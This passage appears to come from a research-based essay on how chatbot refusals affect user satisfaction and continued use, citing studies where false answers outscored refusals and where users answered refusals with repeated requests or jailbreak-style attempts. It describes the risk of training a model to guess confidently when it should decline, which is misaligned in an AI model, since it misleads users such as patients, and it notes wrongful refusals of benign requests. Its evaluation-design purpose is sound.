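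Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated the false answers about 0.8 points out of five less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals. The researchers warn that training a model on ratings like these could teach it to guess when it should decline. A filter that replaced refusals with confident errors could raise satisfaction while leaving a patient worse off.

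Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious. They also reacted more negatively when a chatbot correctly refused a malicious request than when it wrongly refused a benign one. The participants were role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to their assigned motives, but real attackers presumably dislike refusals too. If so, average satisfaction across all users, including attackers, will rise when the filter misses more of the attackers' requests.

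Continued use can be just as misleading. In one of Kireyev's datasets, people seemed more likely to keep writing to GPT-3.5 Turbo after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the non-empty messages they sent next, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request, and 17.3% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 4.6% of messages sent after an answer. A company that counted these messages as successful engagement would be including some attempts to bypass its filter.

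A provider could test whether a recalibration helped honest users by giving clinicians or programmers realistic tasks with the old and new filters. Experts would grade the finished work without knowing which filter was used, counting a useful answer from the fallback model as help and a pleasant but wrong one as a failure.
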